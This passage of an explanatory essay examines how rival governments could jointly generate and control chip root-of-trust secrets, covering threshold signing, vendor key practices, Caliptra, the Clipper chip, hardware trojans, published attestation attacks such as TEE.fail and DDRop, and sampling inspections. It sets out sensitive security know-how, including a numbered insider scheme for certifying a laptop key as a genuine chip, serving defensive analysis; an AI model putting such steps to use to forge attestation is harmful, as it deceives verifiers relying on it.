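Neutral parties do help. With *c* neutral seats, a bloc can't sign alone if *t* is more than *a*. It can't block alone if the other bloc and the neutrals together have at least *t* seats. Both hold when

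*a* < *t* ≤ *a* + *c*,

so one neutral seat is already enough. With three seats for each bloc and three neutrals, *t* can be 4, 5 or 6.

At *t* = 5, a bloc can sign only with two more parties. If the other bloc withdraws, the remaining six can still sign, with one to spare. The three neutrals can't sign alone either. Because 5 is the middle value, forging a signature and blocking one each take five parties.

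### When a neutral is not neutral

The arrangement now depends on the neutrals, who become the obvious people to bribe, threaten or burgle. A burglar who copies a neutral's share can use it without their consent. The table shows how many neutrals one bloc would have to compromise in the 3 + 3 + 3 arrangement, assuming that the other bloc's members stay loyal to it.

| Signatures required | Captured neutrals needed to forge | Captured neutrals needed to block |
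|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |

At *t* = 5, a bloc gains neither power by capturing one neutral, but gains both by capturing two. If all three neutrals join one bloc, it has six seats and the rule no longer constrains it.

Forgery usually seems worse than a blocked signature, because its victims may never find out and the forgers can keep the reconstructed key. Parties who are blocked know at once and can negotiate or replace the key. This favors *t* = 6, if the parties can accept a system that one bloc and one neutral can stop. They might prefer *t* = 5 for a signature that everyone needs every month.

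The neutrals also matter during key generation, which requires an honest majority to be fully secure. Two equal blocs can't count on one, because if either bloc cheats, only half the participants are honest. With three neutrals added to two blocs of three, six of the nine participants are still honest if one bloc cheats.

Nine parties are too many for the ML-DSA scheme of Celi and colleagues. Two seats for each bloc and two neutrals would fit, with *t* = 3 or 4, but a bloc that captured one neutral could then forge signatures at *t* = 3 or block them at *t* = 4. The limit on the number of signers therefore weakens security against capture, at least until somebody demonstrates a larger scheme that governments would trust.

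A plain threshold also treats all seats alike. At *t* = 5, a bloc could sign with one captured neutral and one defector from the other side. The parties could instead require approval from two of the three members in each of at least two groups. One neutral and one defector would then not be enough, because they come from different groups. Blocking a signature would take four absentees, two in each of two groups, instead of five. Brandão and Peralta's call accepts rules of this sort, provided that adding people to a set of signers never stops it from signing. The second step of Ingemarsson and Simmons lets each party name its own deputies. A government could allow two particular neutrals, acting together, to stand in for it, without giving its rival any such power.

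### Keeping shares for years

The counts so far apply to a single moment, but a thief can collect shares over time. Suppose each of nine shares has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief obtains at least five within ten years is then about 1.3%.

The shareholders can shorten the time a thief has by refreshing their shares. Ana, Ben and Chen jointly create a new random line that passes through zero, say 3*x*, and add its heights to their shares, which change from 10, 3 and 7 to 2, 9 and 5. The new shares lie on the line 6 + 7*x*, so the private key is still 6 and the public key is still 18. A thief who took Ana's old 10 and later takes Chen's new 5 would calculate a key of 7 instead of 6. If the nine parties refresh every year, and each refresh also removes any thief from the machines, a thief has to steal five shares within one year. In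 the same example, the chance of that happening in ten years is less than one in 250,000.

A similar procedure can move a key to a new set of shareholders without changing the public key, for instance when a government leaves the agreement. However, if five of the original nine shareholders kept their old shares, they could still reconstruct the key. Refreshing therefore works only if enough shareholders destroy their old shares each time, which means at least five of the nine when *t* = 5. Outsiders can't verify this any better than they could with the burned laptops.

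## Which secrets behind a chip can be made jointly

Rival governments could use distributed key generation and threshold signing for two of the secrets behind a chip's root of trust: the vendor certificate key, used to certify that a device's keys belong to a genuine chip, and the firmware-signing key, used to approve the low-level software that chips will run. These methods don't suit the device secret, because the chip needs the whole secret to sign attestation reports in somebody else's data centre, where no holders of key shares are present.

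| Secret | Who makes it today | Where it lives | How often it is in use | What a copy allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | The manufacturer's equipment or the chip itself | Inside one chip, and sometimes in the manufacturer's records too | Whenever the chip starts up | Impersonating that chip |
| Vendor certificate key | The manufacturer | HSMs at headquarters, and certificate systems at factories | Rarely for the root key, at least once per chip for the key that issues certificates | Passing off any number of other keys as belonging to genuine chips |
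| Firmware-signing key | The manufacturer | With the manufacturer, while chips store only the public half or a hash of it | At each firmware release | Running malicious firmware on every chip that trusts the key |

### What Intel, Nvidia and AMD do

Intel processors with SGX, a feature that shields a program from the rest of the machine, have two device secrets. The factory stores both permanently by blowing fuses, which are microscopic links in the chip. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that the company keeps a copy of one of them, the Provisioning Root Key. Intel uses the copy to calculate the signing key that the processor will derive for itself, then issues a certificate for that signing key. Anyone with access to Intel's copies could therefore sign as any of these processors.

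The other is the Root Seal Key, which helps protect data that programs save on the machine. Intel says it generates these keys at random, burns them into the processors and then removes all traces of them from its systems. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX, instead describes the processor generating the key itself. If Intel's description is right, the key exists outside the chip for a while, and customers have only Intel's word that it deleted every copy.

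Nvidia asks for similar trust. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company burns a private identity key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key, and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. The mention of copies suggests that a factory machine holds the private key at least briefly. After each full reset, the chip derives a separate key for signing attestation reports and certifies it with the identity key.

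AMD's server chips sign with a key that changes with the firmware version. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the company generates each key's certificate when a customer requests it, instead of storing certificates. Customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet, so that they can upgrade without waiting. AMD must therefore be able to work out public keys that the chip has never used.

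On two generations of these chips, four numbers identify a firmware version. Three can each take 128 values and the fourth 256, which makes about 537 million combinations per chip. AMD is unlikely to collect that many public keys from each chip at the factory. More likely, its system holds a secret from which it can derive the chip's keys. But AMD doesn't say so, and there are mathematical methods for deriving a series of public keys without knowing the private ones.

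AMD also has a root certificate key for most product lines and an intermediate key that signs the chips' certificates. Both keys' certificates last 25 years, so a stolen key could be misused for years. For its network switches, Nvidia has a common root key, an intermediate key at headquarters, and a key at each factory that certifies the devices made there.

### Approving firmware together

The firmware-signing key is the closest match to the root KSK. Its owner needs it only occasionally, knows beforehand what it will sign, and has installed the public half in many devices as a trust anchor. Rival governments could create this key by distributed key generation and require, say, five of nine parties to approve each release, so that no single government could sign a malicious update.

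The signers would have to understand what they were signing. In a DNS ceremony, participants compare the hash of a short list of public keys with one that Verisign reads out. A matching hash for a firmware file would show only that everyone had the same file. To learn what the file does, each government would need the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same file from it. Nvidia has instead made its firmware harder to inspect. Nertney writes that it has encrypted firmware since its T4 processor so that attackers could not easily study it for weaknesses.

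Firmware also needs urgent repairs. IANA signs weeks before anyone needs the result, but a flaw that attackers are already exploiting may call for a signature within days. A bloc with enough seats to prevent signing could leave its rival's chips exposed by refusing to sign or by taking a long time to review the code. The parties could agree in advance on a shorter review for emergencies, but attackers would then have a reason to disguise a malicious update as an emergency fix.

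A chip can require joint approval without a joint key. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their products. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips. In the version that CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes, both the vendor and the chip's owner must sign Caliptra's firmware. A chip can store a hash of the owner's public key in fuses, and Caliptra then won't run firmware that lacks a signature from that key. The chip also issues a certificate containing a hash of the owner's key, so a remote verifier can check that the right key is in place.

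Two governments could apply the same idea by each making a key in its own ceremony, on its own equipment, and programming the chip to require both signatures. Neither would have to trust the other's software for distributed key generation, and anyone could see who had approved an update. Either could block any update, as in a 2-of-2 threshold scheme. With more parties, the chip could accept updates signed by, for example, any five of nine.

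Separate signatures from separate keys would also avoid some of the difficulties with post-quantum signatures. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's fuses hold a hash that covers the vendor's elliptic-curve key and either a hash-based key or an ML-DSA key. Efficient threshold signing is unlikely to be possible for hash-based keys and is so far limited to six parties for ML-DSA. Separate signatures have no such limit, but they take up more space and the chip's designers have to allow for them from the start.

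### Certifying blindly

The vendor certificate key could also come from distributed key generation. The root key signs only a few intermediate keys, so a ceremony a few times a year would suffice. But if each factory kept its own issuing key, as with Nvidia's switches, whoever controlled that key could certify anything without consulting the governments. The governments would therefore need joint control of the issuing keys as well.

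An issuing key is much busier. A factory that makes a million chips a year needs a certificate about every 32 seconds, day and night. Threshold signing machines could keep up, but nobody could examine each request as the participants in a DNS ceremony do. Nor would examining it reveal much, because a request is essentially a public key with some details about the device. An insider at the factory could use this as follows:

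1. The insider generates an ordinary key pair on a laptop.
2. They submit the laptop's public key to the signers in place of a real chip's, and record the chip as scrap.
3. The signers, all of them honest, jointly sign a certificate for a genuine chip.
4. The laptop signs attestation reports that describe an approved chip running approved firmware.

A remote verifier would find nothing wrong with these reports, because the signature matches the key, the certificate is valid, and the laptop can copy a firmware fingerprint from the approved list. A valid certificate for a key held in software therefore defeats attestation completely, and requiring more signers would not help. Joint control prevents one government from issuing certificates alone, but it can't ensure that a certified key is held in a chip.

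CHIPS Alliance recognises this danger. In Caliptra 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the certificate system could have submitted their own request and impersonated the chip. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the requests, which should make this harder. Rival governments would still have to trust whoever set up that protection inside the chips.

A manufacturer that knows a chip's device secret can certify the right key but could also impersonate the chip, while one that does not know the secret has to be sure that the public key it receives came from the chip. Intel knows the secret and calculates each processor's key from its own copy of the Provisioning Root Key, so it does not have to trust requests from the factory floor.

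Intel's multiprocessor servers show how a certified key can be used to authenticate a new one. When such a server first starts, often at the customer's site, its processors jointly generate random platform keys. Each processor signs a description of the server with a key derived from its own fuses. Intel's registration service checks these signatures against a database of processors Intel has already certified, a check that a laptop would fail.

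The method depends on Intel having certified the individual processors beforehand, so someone must still issue the first certificate correctly at the factory. It also doesn't keep the new platform keys from Intel, because the processors send them in encrypted form to the registration service. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues explain, a server can have only one registration service at a time. To switch, its owner must delete the keys and generate new ones.

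Inspectors from all the governments could watch the chips on the production line, or audit the certificates later by picking some at random and asking to see the chips. If 100 certificates out of a million were fakes that belonged to laptops, inspecting 1% would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 5% would have a 99.4% chance. If there were only one fake, the chances would be 1% and 5%. Auditing would therefore work best against a government that wanted to misreport thousands of chips. It would not reveal that somebody had copied the secret of a real chip, since the inspectors would find the chip where it should be.

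### Three ways to give a chip its secret

The device secret fits neither precedent well. Each chip has its own, so a ceremony with a dozen people and two safes would be far too slow. Contributors to a trusted setup destroy their shares afterwards, but the chip can't destroy its secret. The manufacturer can inject the secret, let the chip generate it, or derive it from the chip's physical structure.

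Flashbots rejects injection because somebody could keep a copy of the secret. But injection has an advantage for rival governments because a machine outside the chip can accept random numbers from several parties.

If a chip generates its own secret, no outside machine needs to handle the secret before the chip stores it. Caliptra supports both this method and injecting a secret from outside. While the chip is in its manufacturing state, the factory requests the secret through the debugging port. At the next start-up, the chip's permanent code confirms that the chip is in that state, reads 512 bits from its random number generator and passes them to the fuse controller. The factory then runs the procedure that burns them into the fuses.

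Flashbots suggests a stricter design, in which the chip's wiring lets only the random number generator write to the memory that stores the secret. It also suggests generating the secret only after the chip reaches its operator. As many as ten companies may handle a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps, and they cannot copy a secret that does not exist yet. But somebody must then verify and certify that the secret is in a real chip, and the manufacturer is no longer there to do it.

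Engineers can sample the generator's output, but as with the HSM that makes the root KSK, this can't exclude a rigged one.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) gets its randomness from small, accidental manufacturing differences. These give each copy of a circuit its own response, which the chip turns into a key. The response varies a little between readings, so the chip uses error correction to recover the same key each time. Nobody chooses the key, and the chip can recreate it instead of storing it.

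Flashbots argues for PUFs on the grounds that no factory can make two identical ones, any attempt to read the fine structure destroys it, and the variations are unpredictable enough to make a strong key. It prefers to combine a PUF with a random number generator, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

This combination is probably the best choice for a customer who distrusts the companies that handle the chip after it leaves the foundry. It does less for a government that distrusts the designer, because the designer controls the generator, the circuit that reads the PUF, and the logic that combines their outputs, and no outsider contributes a value that might be unknown to the designer.

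### Mixing two secrets

An outsider can contribute if the chip mixes two inputs. Let *a* be a secret from the manufacturer and *b* one from somebody else. The chip calculates

*K* = KDF(*a*, *b*),

where KDF is a key derivation function, a calculation whose output looks random to anyone who lacks part of the input. If *b* is random and long enough, a manufacturer that knows only *a* can't work out *K*. The same goes for a contributor who knows only *b*. This brings the one-honest-participant guarantee to a device secret, provided the chip leaks neither the inputs nor the result.

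Adding the inputs on a clock, as Ana, Ben and Chen did, would hide the result just as well. But if the manufacturer's input was 7 and the other was 9, the result on a 13-hour clock would be 3, and the person who supplied the 9 could recover the 7 by extracting the 3 from the chip and subtracting. With a good key derivation function, the manufacturer's input would remain secret, along with any other keys that depend on it, because nobody has a practical way to run the function backwards.

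The proviso about leaks is demanding because the chip holds both inputs, whereas in a trusted setup no computer ever holds two shares. A hidden circuit that broadcast *K*, or an attacker who extracted it from the chip, would undo even the most careful participant's contribution.

The second input must also come from a second party. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, derives the owner's key by combining the chip creator's root key with an "owner root secret". According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the creator also provides that secret when ownership changes. The formula therefore gives different owners different keys but does not keep those keys secret from the creator.

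Intel's multi-processor servers use real mixing for only some keys. The keys that protect saved data depend on the platform key and on another value unique to the server, and Intel states that the platform key alone can't unlock that data. The attestation keys don't use a second value like this. Intel has to recognise them to certify them, so it derives them from material it knows.

### The Clipper chip

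The US government put joint inputs into the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip it announced in April 1993. Two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, would each hold half of every chip's secret, called the unit key, so that the police could decrypt calls if they had legal authority and both halves. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had reviewed the system, and Miles Smid, who managed the programme at NIST, describe in detail how the chips were programmed.

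Before each session, each agency generated two random values on its own computers with a smartcard. It sealed the values in numbered tamper-detecting packages, which its officers carried to a secure facility. At least one officer from each agency had to be in the room while the chips received their keys. If one of them needed to step out, everybody left, and the door would not open again without officers from both agencies.

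| Value | Source | Use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | One from each agency | Combined with text that the officers typed, to generate the unit keys | Officers erased key-related data from the workstation |
| Unit key | The workstation, one per chip | Written into the chip | The chip kept it, and officers erased the workstation's copy |
| Two key components | The workstation, for each chip | Together they give back the unit key | Each agency took home one set, encrypted, on floppy disks |
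| Key number | One from each agency | Combined into the key that encrypted the components | Each agency kept copies in its safes |

To split a unit key, the workstation picked one component at random and compared it with the key bit by bit to calculate the other, writing 1 where the bits differed and 0 where they matched. For a four-bit key of 0110 and a random component of 1011, the other component is 1101. Either component alone reveals nothing about the key. An agency couldn't read its own component, because decrypting it required both key numbers.

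If the two seeds were properly combined, one honest agency was enough to keep the other from predicting the keys. But a single workstation generated all the keys, and software that secretly saved them would have defeated this protection. Staff had wiped the workstation's hard disk before first use and installed software from sealed packages. At the end of a session, the officers ran a program that erased the key data, then locked the hard disks in a safe that took an officer from each agency to open. This was more practical than burning a laptop after every session, but it meant that the evidence, and any data the program had missed, survived.

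The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so one machine would have needed almost a year of continuous work to program a million, although a factory could use many machines. According to Crypto Museum, a chip initially cost $16 without its keys and $26 with them. The programme was defunct by 1996, and only one product, an AT&T telephone encryptor, had used the chip.

Rival governments could use the same procedure without the key components, since nobody needs to recover an attestation key. Each government would bring a seed, the workstation would write a secret into every chip, and nobody would keep a copy. The officers would also see which physical chip received which key, so certification would no longer be blind. But they would all have to trust the workstation, which would hold every secret during the session. The two American agencies had little trouble accepting this because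 they worked for the same government.

### Caliptra's field entropy

Caliptra allows a second party to contribute much later, after the chip has left the factory. The manufacturer's part is a 512-bit seed for the device secret. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the factory installs this seed while the chip is in its manufacturing state, whereas field entropy, the owner's random contribution, can go into other fuses after the chip has entered production use. It affects some keys but not others:

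| Key | What it does | Does it depend on field entropy? |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | Identifies the chip from the factory onwards and holds the manufacturer's certificate | No |
| LDevID | Gives the chip a fresh identity under its owner | Yes |
| Alias keys | Identify the firmware that is running, and sign for it | Yes |

Each key signs a certificate for the one below it, forming a chain from the manufacturer's certificate for the IDevID to the alias keys. Field entropy is meant to protect an owner whose chip's device secret was stolen before delivery. The thief can calculate the IDevID but not the owner's LDevID or any key derived from it.

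The thief can still cheat a verifier who looks only at the certificates. They can calculate the IDevID on a laptop, invent another LDevID, and sign a certificate for it. The forged chain leads back to the manufacturer just as the real one does. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects each owner to take these steps when the chip arrives:

1. Instruct the chip to program field entropy into its fuses, then restart it so that it derives a new LDevID.
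2. Make sure, by some means besides the IDevID's signature, that the new public key comes from the chip in the building.
3. Record that key and from then on accept only keys that descend from it, even if the IDevID endorses others.

The second step raises the blind-certification problem again, but it is easier here because the owner has the chip in front of them and can disconnect it from the network while it reports its key. A signer in another country can't do that for a factory's output. The owner also has to keep the list of recorded keys, because the chip maker offers no general service for revoking LDevID certificates.

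Field entropy totals 256 bits, and the specification describes its layout both as four 8-byte slots and as two 16-byte slots. The difference matters if an attacker has the device secret, because they can guess the field entropy, derive the LDevID for each guess, and compare it with the chip's public key. An owner who filled only one 8-byte slot would leave 2⁶⁴ possibilities, which an attacker making a trillion guesses a second could try in about seven months. Filling one 16-byte slot would leave 2¹²⁸, far too many to search.

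CHIPS Alliance designed this for one owner, but two governments could share it. Each would fill half of the fuses, contributing 128 bits under either layout. One government could collude with the manufacturer and still not know the keys. Four governments with 8 bytes each would be much less safe, because three of them and the manufacturer could search for the fourth's number. They could instead combine longer contributions on an outside computer, but that computer would have the same power as the Clipper workstation.

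Each government would also have to choose its number on its own equipment and write it to the chip without the other seeing it. If the chip generated the numbers instead, a rigged generator would compromise both contributions. The two governments would then jointly record the new public keys in a shared list and rely on it instead of the manufacturer's certificates.

The fuses can be written only once, so the governments could not refresh their numbers every year as threshold shareholders can refresh their shares. A government that joined the agreement later might find no slots left. Field entropy also does not protect against somebody who reads the fuses after the owner has filled them, for example while the manufacturer has the chip for repair, so the governments would probably have to destroy faulty chips instead of returning them.

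## What a jointly made secret leaves unproved about the chip

If two governments each write a random number into a chip's fuses, they can be confident that neither of them alone knows the resulting keys, but they learn nothing about what the chip will do with those keys. The chip must hold the whole secret to use it, so anyone who has altered its circuits, or later finds a way into them, may be able to obtain the secret even if both governments were honest.

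### One circuit receives every share

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It could leak a key through an unmonitored channel, and it could stay idle until it receives a signal. Flashbots gives the example of a trojan that waits for one particular 64-bit value to pass through the chip. Recognising the value takes a little over 100 logic gates, or 400 transistors, on a chip that may have tens of billions. A tester who doesn't know the value would need almost 600 years to try every possibility at a billion a second.

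*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes even smaller trojans, including one kind that needs only a single logic gate and another that adds no parts and changes only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Many companies send their designs to foreign foundries and can only test the finished chips. These tests are good at finding ordinary defects but bad at finding subtle ones.

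A trojan can also weaken the random number generator. Suppose it leaves the generator with only 32 unpredictable bits, which the chip then scrambles into a 256-bit secret. The secrets would look random, but whoever planted the trojan could try all 4.3 billion possibilities in a few seconds. Similar faults also arise by accident. Mavroudis and colleagues cite a study in which researchers broke 184 keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens whose smartcards had faulty generators. Random numbers from an outside party would have fixed a fault like that, but they don't protect against a circuit that reads the finished key.

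Anyone can test the output of a trusted setup with the pairing checks, even if malicious computers helped to make it. But a chip has to keep working for years, and no calculation on its public key or signatures can show what else its circuits do.

Contributors to a setup can use different software to avoid a shared bug, but chips of one design all have the same flaws. If nine governments contributed secrets to a million identical chips, one design error could expose the secrets in every chip.

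A manufacturer could attack a network without tampering with any genuine chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that nothing in the attestation protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake device. They couldn't necessarily read the data in chips already running, but they could add the fake to a network, possibly without anyone noticing. A jointly held vendor certificate key would make this harder only if the signers could tell which certificate requests came from real chips.

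### What researchers got out of chips on the market

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a customer's program and data encrypted in memory and signs attestation reports about them. This is meant to let the customer use a machine without trusting its owner. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams obtained keys or forged reports from this hardware.

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which needs physical access to the server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The team forged a report from TDX, Intel's feature for protecting virtual machines, and the report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though they had filled it with meaningless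 values. The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

The team also said it had broken attestation for Nvidia's AI processors. SecurityWeek quotes the team's explanation that Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine running on the Intel or AMD processor. So even a perfectly made key inside the Nvidia chip would not have kept this attacker out.

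The vendors mostly declined to treat this as a fault. Intel's short security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves in place an earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that the researchers had told Nvidia in June 2025, and Nvidia had acknowledged the issue and was preparing a statement. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a real repair would require changing the memory encryption hardware inside the processor.

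*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a second physical attack, which uses about $159 of parts. After one brief visit to the server, the attacker can do the rest through software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine with contents of their choosing and made its report describe a trusted one. They could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors. The people they think might get the necessary access include data-centre staff, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and governments that compel a company to let them in.

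Other attacks didn't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that one, called Fabricked, worked every time and let a malicious cloud provider read and change the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for what appears to be the same flaw.

The attack by Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went deeper because it reached the secret from which an AMD chip derives its attestation keys. AMD intended to prevent anyone who broke old firmware from forging reports for newer firmware. The chip starts from a root seed and applies a one-way hash function to it, more times for older versions. Anyone who learns the value for version 3 can hash it once to get the value for version 2, but can't work backwards to version 4. Shen and Qin obtained the root seed and could then forge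 reports for every version. They did this using only software, on the first generation of chips with the feature.

AMD is willing to certify keys for unreleased firmware, which suggests that it keeps a copy of each chip's secret. Repeated hashing makes this almost certain, because AMD has no practical way to calculate the future keys without the seed or something equivalent. The seed is therefore at risk both in the chip and at AMD.

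Shen and Qin reported the last part of the attack on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on an earlier one that exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it would not reassure a government that had to rely on such a chip, because AMD can't replace the code containing the earlier flaw in chips already sold.

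### What this means for a perfectly made key

None of these researchers needed to know how the key was generated. Even if a dozen governments had jointly generated the secrets in these processors, and every contributor had destroyed their share, an attacker who extracted a secret from a finished chip would still have the whole secret.

The DDRop forgery is an even more awkward case, because a key can stay secret and still sign a false statement. The attestation key correctly signed the report that the processor had prepared, but the description in that report was wrong. A key ceremony can limit who knows a key and who can order signatures with it, but it cannot affect what a chip will measure about itself years later.

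The vendors' position makes sense for ordinary customers. As *TEE Anchor* observes, a well-guarded data centre offers better protection against physical attacks. Most customers worry about hackers or a dishonest administrator and can place some trust in the company that controls physical access. But between rival states, the data centre belongs to the country that the other side suspects of cheating, and that country can give its own engineers as much time with the hardware as they want.

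Vendors could take on more of this problem, and AMD has done so at least once. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes the company released in December 2025 for a different attack requiring physical access, even though AMD considered that attack outside the product's scope.

Verifiers could also try to detect tampering. Some ways of extracting a key take hours and probably destroy the chip, so Flashbots suggests sending each chip a fresh random challenge at regular intervals and recording any that go unanswered. This would do little against an attack that takes fifteen minutes unless the challenges came every few minutes, and even then an ordinary network fault would look the same as an attack.

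Baker and colleagues found a poor record for hardware security more generally. One expert told them that researchers had broken every HSM they had obtained. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Baker and colleagues also heard that manufacturers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They acknowledge that the record isn't uniformly bad. People used to break the iPhone's start-up protection routinely, but by the time of their report the publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated for several years.

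### Comparing a chip with its blueprint

To find a trojan, inspectors need something to compare the chip with. Comparing chips with each other would expose a trojan in a few of them, but not one that the designer had put in all of them.

Engineers write code that describes a chip's logic. Software turns the code into a list of connected gates, then arranges the gates into a detailed picture of every layer, from which the foundry prints the chip. To check a chip fully, inspectors would need the code, to make sure it contains nothing malicious, and the picture, to make sure the chip matches the code.

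Companies rarely release a chip's design code or its final layout. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's confidential computing, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan publish much of their code but not the final layout. Even a willing designer usually can't publish the layout, because it reveals details of the manufacturing process that the foundry protects by contract. When Flashbots wrote its essay, the most advanced process with public documentation was 130 nanometres, while the best commercial processes were around 2 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much and make it 5 to 10 times worse on power and speed.

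The foundry could instead show the picture to a few inspectors, who would confirm that it matches the public design and that an image of a real chip matches the picture. One honest inspector would be enough to expose a mismatch, as in the one-honest-participant guarantee, but here the foundry would choose the inspectors. Having rival governments each appoint one would largely remove this objection, but the foundry would have to show its most valuable trade secrets to all of them.

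The most reliable way to examine a chip is to grind it away layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. According to Flashbots, this can find even trojans that change only the dopants. But it destroys the chip, so a chip that passes the test can't be used. The photographs also don't prove which chip they came from, and Flashbots worries that a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer. Rival governments could reduce this danger by cutting up the chips together in one laboratory.

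Infrared imaging is gentler. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show where transistors are absent. The image is coarse, but Flashbots thinks it might reveal a trojan as large as the 400-transistor one. It would probably miss a change to the dopants intended to make a physically unclonable function more predictable. The camera also needs a clear view of the back of the chip, which rules out some anti-tamper coatings. If inspectors imaged the chip first and added the coating afterwards, everyone who received the chip would have to trust them.

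Smaller transistors make it harder for a thief to probe a chip, but they also make it harder for an inspector to photograph.

### How many chips to inspect

Since thorough inspection destroys the chip, inspectors would examine a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of all chips contain a trojan. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is clean is 1 − *f*, so the chance that *m* of them are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

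1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

Inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one if 1% of chips are altered, but only a 3% chance if one in 10,000 is.

| Altered chips | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of inspections rises in proportion to the rarity of the altered chips. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100. At that price, the inspections in the last row would destroy about $900 million worth of chips.

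How much this matters depends on what the cheater wants. Baker and colleagues are concerned with AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A country that wanted to misreport the work of 10,000 chips out of a million would have to alter 1% of them, and 300 inspections would probably catch it. If it altered 100 chips, it could lie only about the work of those 100, provided that verifiers never accept one chip's key as evidence about another chip. But one altered chip might be enough to steal a rival's confidential data. Flashbots suggests assigning finished chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer couldn't send an altered one to a particular customer.

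The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors recognise only half of those they examine, the chance of success falls from 95% to 78%. Baker and colleagues propose a faster method that could cause this problem. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so inspectors could take 100 copies, grind each down to a different layer, and photograph them all at once. This works well for a trojan that the designer put in every chip. But if a trojan is in 1% of chips and shows on only one layer, each inspection would have a one in 100 chance of covering the right layer, and 300 inspections would succeed only about 3% of the time. Inspectors would do better to photograph fewer layers of each chip, such as those in a small security block, provided that the trojan would have to be there.

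The sample of chips to destroy must be unpredictable, and a key ceremony would help with this. After the factory has finished a batch and recorded every serial number, each government could commit to a secret random number and then reveal it. The sum of the numbers would determine which chips are destroyed, so one honest government would be enough to stop the others from steering the choice. The governments would have to treat a refusal to reveal a number as a violation, since one that disliked the likely result might otherwise back out.

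Even perfect inspection would not have prevented TEE.fail or DDRop, because those attacks exploited the way the processors were meant to work, and an inspector would have found that the processors matched Intel's blueprint.

### Sharing a key between chips from different makers

Mavroudis and colleagues designed Myst to work without relying on inspection. They assumed that some chips were malicious, that nobody could tell which, and that at least one was sound. Myst is the closest hardware counterpart to the guarantee that one honest participant is enough.

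Myst splits a key among several chips from different manufacturers, so an attacker would have to compromise all of their supply chains. The chips create the key by distributed key generation, and each commits to its share before any of them reveals a public value. The private key is the sum of the shares, as when Ana, Ben and Chen added their secret numbers, and no chip ever calculates that sum.

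Two of the three chips can't reconstruct the key, even if both are malicious and collude. The key stays secret even if all three are malicious, as long as different attackers control them and don't cooperate. If each chip independently had a 10% chance of being compromised, all three would be compromised in one case out of a thousand.

The researchers built a board with 120 smartcards and measured how much time the sharing cost:

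| Operation | Time | Effect of adding chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | About 517 milliseconds | Almost none, under 1% |
| Decryption | About 119 milliseconds | Almost none, under 1% |
| Generating a key | About 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one | About 90 milliseconds for each further chip |

The signing time excludes a preparation step of about 169 milliseconds per signature, which the cards can do beforehand. With its 120 cards divided into 40 groups of three, the board produced 77 signatures a second. Certifying a factory's chips would use little of that capacity. The main expense is buying several chips instead of one.

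Rivals using Myst would need chips from independent designers as well as independent foundries, because a trojan in a common design would be in every chip. They would also have to trust an operator to supply sound software for all the chips and to choose a diverse set. A computer with permission to use the board can have it sign something false without learning the key. In the arrangement that best protects the key, every chip has to take part, so a single malicious chip can stop all signing.

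The available cryptography has improved since 2017 with FROST and the ML-DSA scheme of Celi and colleagues. That scheme allows at most six parties, but the limit would matter little here because six independent manufacturers would be plenty and might be hard to find.

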